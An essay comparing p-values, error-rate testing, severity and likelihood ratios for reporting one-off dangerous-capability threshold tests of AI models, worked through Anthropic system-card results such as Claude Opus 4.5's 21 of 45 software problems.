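# Likelihood ratios or p-values for one-off threshold tests of dangerous AI capabilities

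## Threshold tests of dangerous AI capabilities and how their results are reported

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or running AI research without human help. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model and publish the results in a system card, a long technical document that accompanies the release. In most of the tests, the developer gives the model a set of tasks, often a few dozen, and compares its score with a threshold.

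A score near the threshold leaves some doubt about which side of it the model's ability lies on, because a model that solves 21 of 45 problems might well have solved 24 of another 45 that were just as hard. Statisticians have long disagreed about how to express that doubt. Most use a significance test, which yields a p-value, but a smaller group prefers the likelihood ratio, which the American statistician Richard Royall made the core of his theory of evidence. Under his law of likelihood, a result favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Whether developers should report likelihood ratios for threshold tests depends partly on what they use the tests for and partly on what they already report.

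### From a score to a conclusion

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, while an evaluation threshold is the score on one test at which the developer changes its conclusion or looks more closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both. One of its capability thresholds in 2025, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No test measures that ability directly, so Anthropic set evaluation thresholds on smaller tasks that such a researcher would have to be able to do.

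Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 divides the company's evaluations into two kinds. In a rule-out evaluation, the developer takes a low score to show that the model lacks the capability. A score above the threshold means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out, not that the model has it. Similarly, an electrician must be able to read a circuit diagram, but being able to read one doesn't make someone an electrician. A rule-in evaluation has a higher bar, usually consistent and reliable performance on tasks that would be worrying in themselves, so a high score counts as positive evidence that the model has the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests at the time were rule-out evaluations.

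Two tests on long virology tasks each had a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. A score under 50% ruled out the ability to help people with basic technical training towards a biological weapon, a score over 80% ruled it in, and a score in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% on one test and 91.2% on the other.

The thresholds came from various sources. For a set of virology questions that include images, Anthropic used the average score of human experts, which was 22.1%, and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance for a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Either the participants with access to the model had to score more than twice as high as those with only the internet, or their protocols had to contain fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The participants with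 the model scored 1.97 times as high and made 5.8 critical failures on average. For a set of questions on "creative biology", Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where a threshold should lie.

According to Anthropic, none of these numbers alone settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. The company describes evaluation thresholds as a "useful reference point" for a judgement that people make afterwards. One internal team tests the model and writes up its findings, a second team criticises the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide.

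Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.604 on a suite of small research tasks, against a rule-out threshold of 0.6. By Anthropic's definitions, the suite could therefore no longer rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, partly because none of the 18 staff members it surveyed, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, believed that the model could fully replace a junior researcher. That conclusion may well have been right, and a margin of 0.004 is a poor reason to change one's mind. But if the model had scored 0.596, Anthropic's stated rule would have let the company be confident that the capability was absent, on an equally thin margin.

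### Twenty-one problems out of 45

Another result in the same card is a better statistical example because it is a simple count. SWE-bench Verified is a public collection of real software problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a bug report and the relevant code and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. Anthropic used the 45 valid problems that were estimated to take a software engineer more than an hour. The threshold was a success rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%, and would have exceeded the threshold with 23. Anthropic reported the result as "just below the threshold for saturation", the point at which a test is too easy to be informative.

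Those two problems made little practical difference. Anthropic used the 45 problems as a proxy for a capability it called a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person between two and eight hours. It aimed to have its third level of security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint, and it had already put Opus 4.5 under that level. The example is still useful because the arithmetic would be the same if a great deal had depended on the result.

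"Pass" and "fail" are confusing words for the results of dangerous-capability tests. In software testing, to pass is to solve the problem, and Anthropic accordingly gives its threshold as a "pass rate". A higher pass rate means the model is closer to a dangerous capability, but a reader who hears that a model "passed its safety evaluation" will think the developer found nothing to worry about. Rule-out evaluations add to the confusion because the model's failure is the reassuring outcome. "Below-threshold" and "above-threshold" avoid the problem, so 21 of 45 should be called a below-threshold result.

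### The binomial model and the p-value

Estimating ability from a count of solved problems requires a description of how chance affects the score. The simplest is the binomial model, which assumes that the AI has the same probability of solving each problem and that success on one problem does not change its chances on the next. Under these assumptions, a single unknown number, the success rate, describes the AI's ability on problems of this type. Neither assumption is quite true of real software problems, some of which are much harder than others. The threshold also refers to ten trials per problem, whereas the simplest calculation treats the result as 45 independent attempts, one at each problem.

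If the success rate is *p*, the probability of solving exactly *k* problems out of *n* is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different ways to choose which *k* of the *n* problems the model solves. With three problems and a success rate of 50%, for instance, there are three ways to solve exactly two, each with probability 1/8, which makes 0.375 in all. With 45 problems the numbers grow, but the principle is the same. There are about 35.2 trillion possible patterns of success and failure, and about 3.77 trillion of them contain exactly 21 successes. At a success rate of 50% all patterns are equally probable, so the probability of exactly 21 is 3.77 divided by 35.2, or 0.107.

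A p-value is the probability, if a stated hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the hypothesis is that Opus 4.5 has a success rate of exactly 50%, the threshold. Lower scores count as more extreme, because a developer who hopes to rule out a capability wants to know whether the score is surprisingly low. The p-value is therefore the probability of 21 or fewer successes. If the success rate is 50%, a score of 22 or below is as probable as a score of 23 or above, so each has a probability of 0.5. Subtracting the probability of exactly 22 successes, which is 0.117, gives a p-value of 0.383.

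A model right at the threshold would score 21 or lower in about 38 of every 100 such tests, so a score of 21 does very little to rule out that the model is at the threshold. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the success rate is 50%, so it cannot be read as a 38% chance that this assumption is true.

The conclusion also depends on which hypothesis the tester states. Suppose the tester had been worried about a model with a 60% success rate. Such a model would score 21 or lower only about 5% of the time (p = 0.048). By the common convention that treats p-values under 0.05 as significant, the same score of 21 would count as evidence against a 60% success rate.

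### The likelihood function and the likelihood ratio

With the result fixed at 21 of 45, the binomial formula also gives the probability of that exact result at each possible success rate. This probability, as a function of the unknown success rate, is called the likelihood function.

| Success rate | Probability of exactly 21 of 45 | Relative to a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0076 | 0.07 |
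| 40% | 0.0786 | 0.73 |
| 46.7% | 0.1185 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.1073 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.0233 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.0006 | 0.006 |

The function peaks at 46.7%, the share of problems the model solved, and falls on both sides. The values in the right-hand column are informative only when compared with one another. Even the best-fitting rate gives the observed score a probability of only 0.12, because 45 problems allow 46 different scores and the probability is spread over them. The values are not the probabilities of the different success rates, and they do not add up to one.

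Each such comparison is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The two hypotheses could be a success rate of 40%, well below the threshold, and one of 60%, well above it. The model solved 21 problems and failed to solve 24. Each success was 1.5 times as probable under 60% as under 40% (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure was 1.5 times as probable under 40%. The 21 successes cancel 21 of the failures, leaving three failures, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, in favour of 40%. The number of ways to choose 21 problems also cancels, because it is the same under both hypotheses.

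For rates of 40% and 50%, the table gives a ratio of 0.73, so the result favours 50% by a factor of 1.36. Although the score was below the threshold, it is slightly better evidence for a model at the threshold than for one ten points under it, because 46.7% is closer to 50% than to 40%. A factor of 1.36 is very weak evidence, and anyone who had no firm view before seeing it should have none afterwards. But the comparison shows that a score below the threshold need not be evidence for any particular ability below it, which the phrase "just below the threshold" conceals.

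Both measures use the same model. A p-value is calculated under one hypothesis and includes the probabilities of scores that did not occur, here every score from 0 to 20. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of only the observed score under two hypotheses.

Anthropic reports the score of 21 out of 45 with the threshold and the words "just below", but gives no p-value and no interval around the score. It reports 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6, and 1.97 against a threshold of 2, in the same way. Developers often publish only a score and a threshold, with no statistical test, although the debate over p-values and likelihood ratios can give the impression that they already publish p-values. In these cases, either a likelihood ratio or a p-value would add information that is currently missing.

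### What developers do with thresholds now

Anthropic has changed its practice since Opus 4.5. Older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required it to decide which level of safeguards applied to each model, so it tied each evaluation to a yes-or-no threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened the link between evaluations and thresholds. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first card under the new version, Anthropic says it will put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on an overall assessment of risk. It must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's capability thresholds.

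Part of the reason is that Mythos Preview saturated many of the evaluations with objective scores. That left Anthropic with trends over time, which it calls noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it calls subjective. By the summer the company was also putting less weight on exactly when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, says that determining precisely whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential" where the right safeguards are already in place. The thresholds have also changed. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, list updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic dates the current version of the policy, 3.4, to July 8, 2026.

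Numerical thresholds are still used, but under another name. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic sets "benchmarks of notable capability" for its biological tests. On the two long virology tasks, the benchmark is a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology questions with images, the benchmark is still the experts' average of 22.1%, and the model scored 58%. Another test involves designing DNA that evades the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies. The lower of its two levels of concern requires success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one.

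Statistics would add little to the last two results, which are far from their thresholds, but would be more useful for the 0.81 that Mythos 5.1 scored on the first virology task, where the threshold was 0.80. Another result in the same card suggests how far scores can drift for reasons unrelated to ability. After Anthropic updated the software for the questions with images, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably regards these differences as meaningless, but they are three or four times the margin by which Mythos 5.1 cleared 0.80. One figure in the card gives 95% intervals for the image questions and the DNA test, which Anthropic calculated by bootstrapping (repeatedly redrawing samples from the observed results to see how much the average varies). When it discusses the biological benchmarks, Anthropic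 compares scores with them directly, without a significance test.

For the later models, the conclusions rest mainly on overall judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with new ones. It bases the second finding on the whole range of evaluations, on which the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and on weaknesses that had not improved. On AI research, it cites two observations, neither of which is a score on a set of tasks: the model is far from replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and the company sees no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Outside testing has not restored the earlier kind of comparison either. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days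 of access, but it was examining whether AI had dramatically sped up research at Anthropic and did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

Other large developers also treat a high score as a reason to investigate further. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of capability that really concerns it, so that a closer assessment begins before a model reaches that level. OpenAI, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, attached "indicative thresholds" to its automated tests. A model that reaches one may have the capability in question, and the company investigates further before deciding whether it does. If a model scores above such a threshold by chance, the developer has some extra work to do, but if it scores below by chance, the closer assessment may never happen.

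Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card at length, criticises the move towards overall judgement, describing such assessments of Anthropic's newest models as ultimately "a function of vibes". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons. In one exercise with that model, no team's report has so far scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he complains that the company does not make clear what higher number would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Calculating a likelihood ratio for Mythos 5.2 would require that information, because someone would first have to state what scores to expect from a model that does have the capability.

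## The case for significance tests and controlled error rates

A developer that states in advance which scores will lead to which conclusion can calculate how often its rule will be wrong before it tests any model. Anthropic's rule for the 45 software problems set the threshold between 22 and 23. If the problems are independent trials, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score below the threshold about 9% of the time. A model with a true rate of 40% would score above it equally often.

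Supporters of significance testing regard such percentages as the most important fact about an evaluation. A threshold triggers an action, and nobody can tell from a single score whether the action was right. But the developer controls the number of problems and the cut-off, and if it chooses both well, it will rarely clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. A regulator that has to rely on several companies' verdicts about dozens of models may well care more about these error rates than about the strength of the evidence in any one case.

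An error rate is meaningful even if a developer tests a given model only once, because the long run it describes need not consist of repetitions of the same test. Jerzy Neyman, who worked out the theory of error rates with Egon Pearson around 1930, makes this argument in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) against the common objection that a one-off test has no long run. The long run can include tests in astronomy, road traffic and radiation biology, each with its own hypotheses and error rate, and the overall share of errors will be close to the average of the rates that the researchers chose. If developers ran 200 different evaluations on models that had the capability in question, each with a 5% chance of clearing the model, they would wrongly clear about ten. AI evaluations fit the argument less well than Neyman's examples do, because developers often give the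 same questions to closely related models, so many of the errors could happen together.

### Fisher's test and Neyman and Pearson's rule

The significance test in today's textbooks combines two methods whose inventors disagreed. The British statistician Ronald Fisher tested one hypothesis at a time, without requiring the researcher to name an alternative, and took a small p-value as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. On this approach, the p-value of 0.38 against a success rate of 50% is a complete report.

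Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for acting. In their method, a researcher names two competing hypotheses and decides which of the two possible mistakes is more important to avoid, which Neyman calls the error of the first kind. The researcher sets the probability of that error at an acceptably low level, the significance level, and then looks for the test with the greatest power, which is the probability of avoiding the other error. The resulting cut-off assigns every possible score to one of two actions. Neyman called this inductive behaviour, in contrast to Fisher's inductive reasoning, and insisted that nobody can say which test is best without an alternative hypothesis.

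For the 45 software problems, the more important error is presumably clearing a model whose success rate is 50% or more. If the developer accepts up to a 5% chance of this error, the cut-off has to be 16, because a model with a 50% success rate would score 16 or lower 3.6% of the time and 17 or lower 6.8% of the time. Under this rule the developer would not clear Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 21, and it would treat a score of 17 or 40 the same way. The American philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) explains that such rules are appealing because their error probabilities stay below limits that the user fixed beforehand, "regardless of which hypothesis is correct".

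With only 45 problems, that protection can lead to many needless investigations. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score 16 or lower only a third of the time, so the developer would investigate two out of three such models. At a true rate of 30%, the power rises to 84%. The developer would need roughly 270 problems, six times as many as it had, to have 95% power against a rate of 40%.

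### Which hypothesis to test

Neyman illustrates the choice of which hypothesis to test with a food additive that may cause cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless product, so it will want to test the hypothesis that the additive is safe and reject it only if the data strongly contradict it. Consumers are more worried about approving an additive that causes cancer, so they will want to test the hypothesis that it does, with a very small probability of wrongly rejecting it. The choice between these hypotheses depends on whose losses count for more, which is not a mathematical question.

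An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position, and the choice of hypothesis changes the p-value in the running example. The p-value is 0.38 if the hypothesis is that the success rate is 50% or more, since low scores then count against it. If the hypothesis is instead that the rate is 50% or less, high scores count against it, and the p-value is 0.72 because a model at exactly 50% would solve 21 or more problems 72% of the time. (The two p-values add up to more than 1 because both include the probability of solving exactly 21.) Both are far above 0.05, so we can't reject either hypothesis.

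A developer that had tested only the hypothesis "50% or less" could truthfully report no significant evidence of a success rate above the threshold, but this would be poor grounds for reassurance. At the 5% level, the test rejects that hypothesis only if the model solves at least 29 problems, and a model with a true success rate of 60% would do that only a third of the time. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) calls it a fallacy of acceptance to treat a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it.

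Testing "50% or less" also rewards a developer for testing less. With only ten problems, the model would have to solve nine for a significant result, and a model with a true rate of 70% would go undetected 85% of the time. With the hypothesis reversed, the developer could clear a model only if it solved at most one of the ten, and a harmless model would probably face further investigation. Since the developer decides how much testing to do, it makes sense to choose the hypothesis that gives it a reason to do more.

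The same problem affects tests in which nothing bad happens. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a known rate of harmful answers would get a clean result. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time. Reducing that figure to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or 299 if the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100. A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore useful evidence about common failures but almost worthless as evidence about rare ones, which include some of the most serious.

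*Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, takes the consumer's side of Neyman's example by treating the certification of an unsafe model as the error of the first kind. It considers tests in which an imperfect automatic judge marks the model's answers. The proposed procedure kept the probability of certifying an unsafe model below 5% even when the judge had a high rate of false positives. This again reduced the test's power, and when the judge was bad enough, the large number of marked answers no longer made up for the noise.

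### Non-inferiority tests and confidence bounds

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they compare a new drug with an established one, because a small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the new drug is as good. They therefore use a non-inferiority test, for which they first choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate. They test the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least that much, and conclude that it is good enough only if they can reject that hypothesis. An equivalence test applies the same method in both directions, using two one-sided tests. For dangerous capabilities only the upper side matters, since a model that is weaker than expected is no threat.

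Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that people often argue an AI system is safe by claiming it is "no worse than baseline". This is a non-inferiority claim, and it means little without a stated limit on how much worse the system can be.

For a threshold test, the developer would name the lowest success rate that worries it and test the hypothesis that the model's rate is at least that high. If that rate is 50%, a score of 21 does not rule it out, but if it is 60%, the p-value is 0.048 and the developer can rule out a rate that high at the 5% level. The developer needs to name the rate before it sees the score, because otherwise it may settle on 60% simply because that rate gives a significant result.

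Another way around this problem is to report the tightest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivially small effect would be statistically significant, so the useful question was how large the effect could be.

In the running example, the tightest margin is the lowest success rate that the test rejects at the 5% level given a score of 21. As the assumed rate rises, the probability of solving 21 or fewer falls, reaching 5% at 59.9%. This figure is also the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Limits calculated this way fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The limit for Opus 4.5 is almost ten percentage points above the threshold.

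Upper limits are just as useful when the count is zero. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation system made no false admissions in a control group of 20 components. The paper gives the 95% upper limit, 13.9%, and confirms safety only because this is below a tolerance of 20% set in advance. A count of zero on AdvBench's 520 prompts has an upper limit of 0.57%. Kaur points out that a developer can publish such a figure without collecting new data.

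Uplift studies compare how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that these studies have enough participants for 95% power, at a 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. They reason that overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and they criticize most existing studies as too small. For the same reason, they want lenient corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because strict ones can hide real risks. If a result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test before anyone claims safety.

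This would be a clear improvement, but if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it doesn't go far enough. Behavioural science usually accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. The proposal lowers the chance of a miss to 5%, which makes the two errors equally likely, when the worse error should be rarer. The fivefold improvement that the study would be designed to detect is also large. Anthropic's threshold in its virus-protocol trial was a twofold improvement, which a study just large enough to detect a fivefold one could easily miss.

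Neyman leaves the acceptable error rate to the user's judgement, and 5% is only a convention. Kaur instead derives a standard from how bad each error would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it should demand a result 100 times as probable under acceptable risk as under elevated risk. But this calculation needs a prior probability, and Mayo and Spanos stress that Neyman and Pearson developed their tests to avoid relying on one.

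### Severity

A developer might still wonder what a procedure's error rate shows about the model it has just tested. Mayo has spent much of her career on that question. She and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high mark in a difficult exam. On Neyman's view, we may conclude that she has mastered the material because people who always draw that conclusion from such marks are seldom wrong. Mayo and Spanos think the better reason is that this student would almost certainly have got a lower mark if she had not mastered most of the material.

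They turn this into a two-part requirement. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and if the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well had the hypothesis been false. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) applies the same idea to errors, saying that a test is a good indication that an error is absent only if it would very probably have detected the error had it been present.

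The severity calculation for the claim that Opus 4.5's success rate is below 60% assumes that the rate is exactly 60%, because that is the hardest case to distinguish from the claim if the claim is false. Any score above 21 would have agreed less well with the claim. The severity is therefore the probability that a model with a 60% success rate would score above 21, which is 0.95. For the claim that the rate is below 50%, the same calculation gives only 0.62.

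| Claim about the success rate | Severity, given 21 of 45 |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | 0.35 |
| Below 50% | 0.62 |
| Below 55% | 0.83 |
| Below 60% | 0.95 |
| Below 65% | 0.99 |

A severity of 0.62 means that a model right at the threshold would have done better than Opus 4.5 only 62% of the time, so the test had little chance of showing that the claim was false. It is not the probability that the claim is true. The claim that the rate is *above* 40% has a severity of 0.78, so the below-threshold result is better evidence that the model's success rate exceeds 40% than that it is under 50%.

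Each figure in the table is one minus the p-value for the opposite hypothesis, and the severity reaches 0.95 at the upper confidence limit of 59.9%. Severity therefore adds no new arithmetic to the non-inferiority test. *Confirming the Null* (2024) treats a successful equivalence test as a severe test, provided that the margin is strict enough. Mayo adds an interpretation and the practice of assessing several claims, where a confidence interval gives a single limit. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) counts both as improvements on confidence intervals.

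In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), the statistician Christian Robert remarks that severity has had no noticeable effect on the theory or practice of testing. He considers it ineffective in practice because users have to calibrate it twice. In the running example, somebody has to decide which success rate matters and how much severity is enough. The first decision is easier here than in most research, since a developer with an evaluation threshold has already named a rate. The second is as much a matter of convention as the 5% significance level.

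### Mayo's case against the law of likelihood

Mayo thinks the law of likelihood, by which a result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, fails as an account of evidence because it lacks any such requirement. Her main objection, in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), is that one can always find a rival hypothesis that fits the data better. The statistician George Barnard described this rival as the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For example, the hypothesis that Opus 4.5 was bound to solve exactly the 21 problems it solved and fail at the other 24 gives the observed pattern of successes and failures a probability of 1. A success rate of 50% gives the same pattern a probability of one in 35 trillion, so the likelihood ratio is 35 trillion to one in favour of the tailored hypothesis. If the model had solved a different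 21, the ratio would have favoured a different tailored hypothesis just as strongly. Someone who may choose the rival after seeing the results is therefore certain to find "evidence" against the 50% rate, even if it is correct.

Royall accepted this consequence and gave his own example. You shuffle an ordinary-looking pack of cards, turn over the top one and find the ace of diamonds. That result is certain if the pack is made up of 52 aces of diamonds and has a 1 in 52 chance if the pack is normal, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick pack. Royall counted the card as evidence for the trick pack, but not enough to make it probable, because trick packs are very rare. In his view, what the evidence shows, what to believe and what to do are three separate questions, and a likelihood ratio is an answer only to the first.

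In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo gives two reasons for rejecting Royall's defence. First, two researchers may arrive at the same plausible hypothesis, one before seeing the data and the other by searching the data for something that fits. The prior probability and likelihood ratio are the same in both cases, yet only the first researcher's hypothesis risked being contradicted by the data. Second, the defence relies on the prior beliefs of the person drawing the inference to block bad inferences, and that person is the one most likely to favour a pet theory. The second reason matters especially for AI evaluations, because the person judging what is plausible often works for the company that wants to release the model.

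Her main objection is weaker, though, when everyone agrees on a statistical model. Commenting on the same post, the pharmacologist Michael Lew argues that one may compare likelihoods only within a single model. The binomial model assumes that all 45 problems share one success rate, which rules out the made-to-measure hypothesis. The best possible rival to 50% is then 46.7%, and its likelihood is only 1.11 times as high. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked Lew what prevents anyone from enlarging the model to include the excluded hypothesis. That is a reasonable question for software problems, because an AI may well solve the same easy ones every time and fail at the same hard ones. Even so, a hypothesis about these 45 problems does not predict performance on the next 45, which is what a developer needs to know.

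Mayo also objects that likelihood ratios are only comparative. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, she complains that she can learn that one hypothesis is less likely than another without knowing whether she has evidence for or against either, and that the answer varies greatly with the alternative. The running example supports her, since the score favours 40% over 60% but also 50% over 40%. A developer could present the same 21 problems as mild evidence of low ability or as very slight evidence of ability at the threshold.

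It is also unclear how large a likelihood ratio has to be to mean anything. Ian Hacking, the philosopher who named the law of likelihood in 1965, later abandoned it, partly because equal ratios in very different problems did not seem to represent equal support. In 1930, Pearson and Neyman had proposed judging a ratio by how often one that large would occur if the hypothesis it counts against were true. This makes the ratio's interpretation depend on error rates. Mayo grants that the chance of being misled has an upper limit when the tester has named two specific success rates in advance.

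Significance testers have a similar freedom, since their p-value also depends on the rate they choose to test. Both sides therefore have reason to want developers to name the important rates before testing. Mayo thinks a hypothesis has passed a poorer test if someone chose it to fit the score, or if the tester kept collecting data until the result looked right. For Royall, however, the likelihood ratio between 40% and 60% is 3.4 regardless of when someone first thought of comparing the two rates.

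## The case for likelihood ratios: Royall's law

Royall could disregard when a researcher thought of a comparison because he defined evidence very narrowly. In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), he based a theory of inference on the law of likelihood. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (Baskurt and Strug, 2016) credits the usual statement of the law to Hacking: an observation supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it was more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Neither the researcher's plans nor the other results that could have occurred affect that strength.

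The law applies only when both hypotheses give the observed result a definite probability. It therefore covers "a success rate of 60%" but not "a success rate of 50% or more". *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) tries to extend it to hypotheses like the second.

### Evidence, belief and action

Rohde (2004) uses a medical test to illustrate Royall's three questions, about evidence, belief and action, in the Johns Hopkins lecture notes *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*. The test is positive for 95% of people who have a disease and for 2% of people who don't. After a positive result, a doctor might think that the result is evidence of the disease, that the patient probably doesn't have it, and that the patient should be treated for it anyway.

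All of these conclusions can be right at once. If fewer than about 2% of similar patients have the disease, most positive results come from people without it. Treatment may still be sensible if the disease is deadly and the treatment is mild. A positive result is evidence of the disease, regardless of how rare the disease is or how harsh the treatment is, because the result is 47.5 times as probable with the disease as without it.

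An evaluation threshold combines the three questions, because a score on one side of it leads directly to a conclusion or an action. A likelihood ratio separates them, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree about the score. Rohde describes the ratio as the factor by which the evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose one reader of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 thought beforehand that success rates of 40% and 60% were equally probable, while another thought 60% was four times as probable. The score of 21 out of 45 favours the 40% rate by about 3.4 to 1. The first reader should now give that rate a probability of 77% and the second should give it 46%, a difference due only to their starting odds.

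Mayo rejects Royall's theory because she disagrees with his answer to the question about evidence. But she writes in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* that the division sounds "quite sensible" at first, and that statisticians and philosophers of various persuasions have accepted it.

### Why Royall rejected p-values

Royall thinks a p-value answers none of the three questions well. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior probability, and deciding what to do also requires knowing how bad each possible mistake would be. Significance testers could accept both points, but they are less likely to accept his third, that a p-value doesn't measure evidence.

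Rohde gives an example with 30 trials and two hypotheses, that the success rate is 25% and that it is 75%. If 15 trials succeed, the p-value against 25% is 0.003, which most researchers would call highly significant. But 15 is halfway between the counts expected under the two hypotheses, so it is equally probable under both and the likelihood ratio is 1. If 12 trials succeed, the best test at roughly the 5% level rejects 25% in favour of 75%, even though 12 successes are 729 times as probable under 25%.

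A significance tester could fairly reply that neither hypothesis looks true after 15 successes, and that the low p-value correctly casts doubt on a rate of 25%. Mayo's severity requirement would also rule out inferring a rate of 75% from that p-value. The example is still a problem for a developer that has described only two kinds of model, one harmless and one dangerous, and treats rejecting one description as support for the other.

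Royall also objected that p-values depend on results that nobody observed. In another of Rohde's examples, two researchers run 20 trials in a country where only one of them speaks the language. An assistant reports six successes. The researcher who speaks the language would have understood any number, but the other knows only the word for "six" and could have learned only whether the number was six. To test the hypothesis that the success rate is 50%, the first researcher calculates the probability of six or fewer successes and gets a p-value of 0.06. The second calculates the probability of exactly six and gets 0.04. They heard the same report of the same trials, but only the second has a significant result. Their likelihood ratios are identical for every pair of success rates.

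The same thing would happen with the 45 software problems. Someone who could learn only whether Opus 4.5 had solved exactly 21 would get a p-value of 0.107 against a success rate of 50%. Someone who could see any score gets 0.383 for the same result. Mayo would say that the two observers used procedures with different error rates, so their p-values should differ. Royall holds that error rates describe the procedures, and that the strength of the evidence depends only on what was seen.

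Large p-values are just as hard to interpret. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, points out that when a hypothesis is true and the measurements are continuous, a p-value near 0 is as probable as one near 1. No p-value is therefore large enough to count in favour of the hypothesis. In very large samples, even a tiny p-value may mean little. Rohde considers 20,500 successes in 100,000 trials. The p-value against a rate of 20% is about 0.00004, but the likelihood function shows at a glance that the rate is only just above 20%.

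### Benchmarks of 8 and 32

Judging whether a ratio of 3.4 is weak or strong requires a standard of comparison. Royall's standard was an experiment with two urns, one containing only white balls and the other half white and half red. Someone picks an urn without knowing which it is and draws balls from it, putting each one back. Each white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so it doubles the likelihood ratio. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, and five give 32.

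Most people would begin to suspect that the balls came from the all-white urn after three white balls, and would be fairly sure of it after five. On this basis, Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, call ratios under 8 weak evidence and ratios over 32 strong. They describe a ratio of 20 as moderate or "fairly strong", and treat 8 and 32 as reference points on a gradual scale.

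The urns also make it easier to judge the evidence in 21 successes and 24 failures. The last column of this table gives the number of white balls in a row that would be equally strong evidence.

| Success rates compared | Rate favoured | Likelihood ratio | White balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7% and 50% | 46.7% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% and 60% | 40% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% and 60% | 50% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% and 70% | 50% | 180 | 7.5 |

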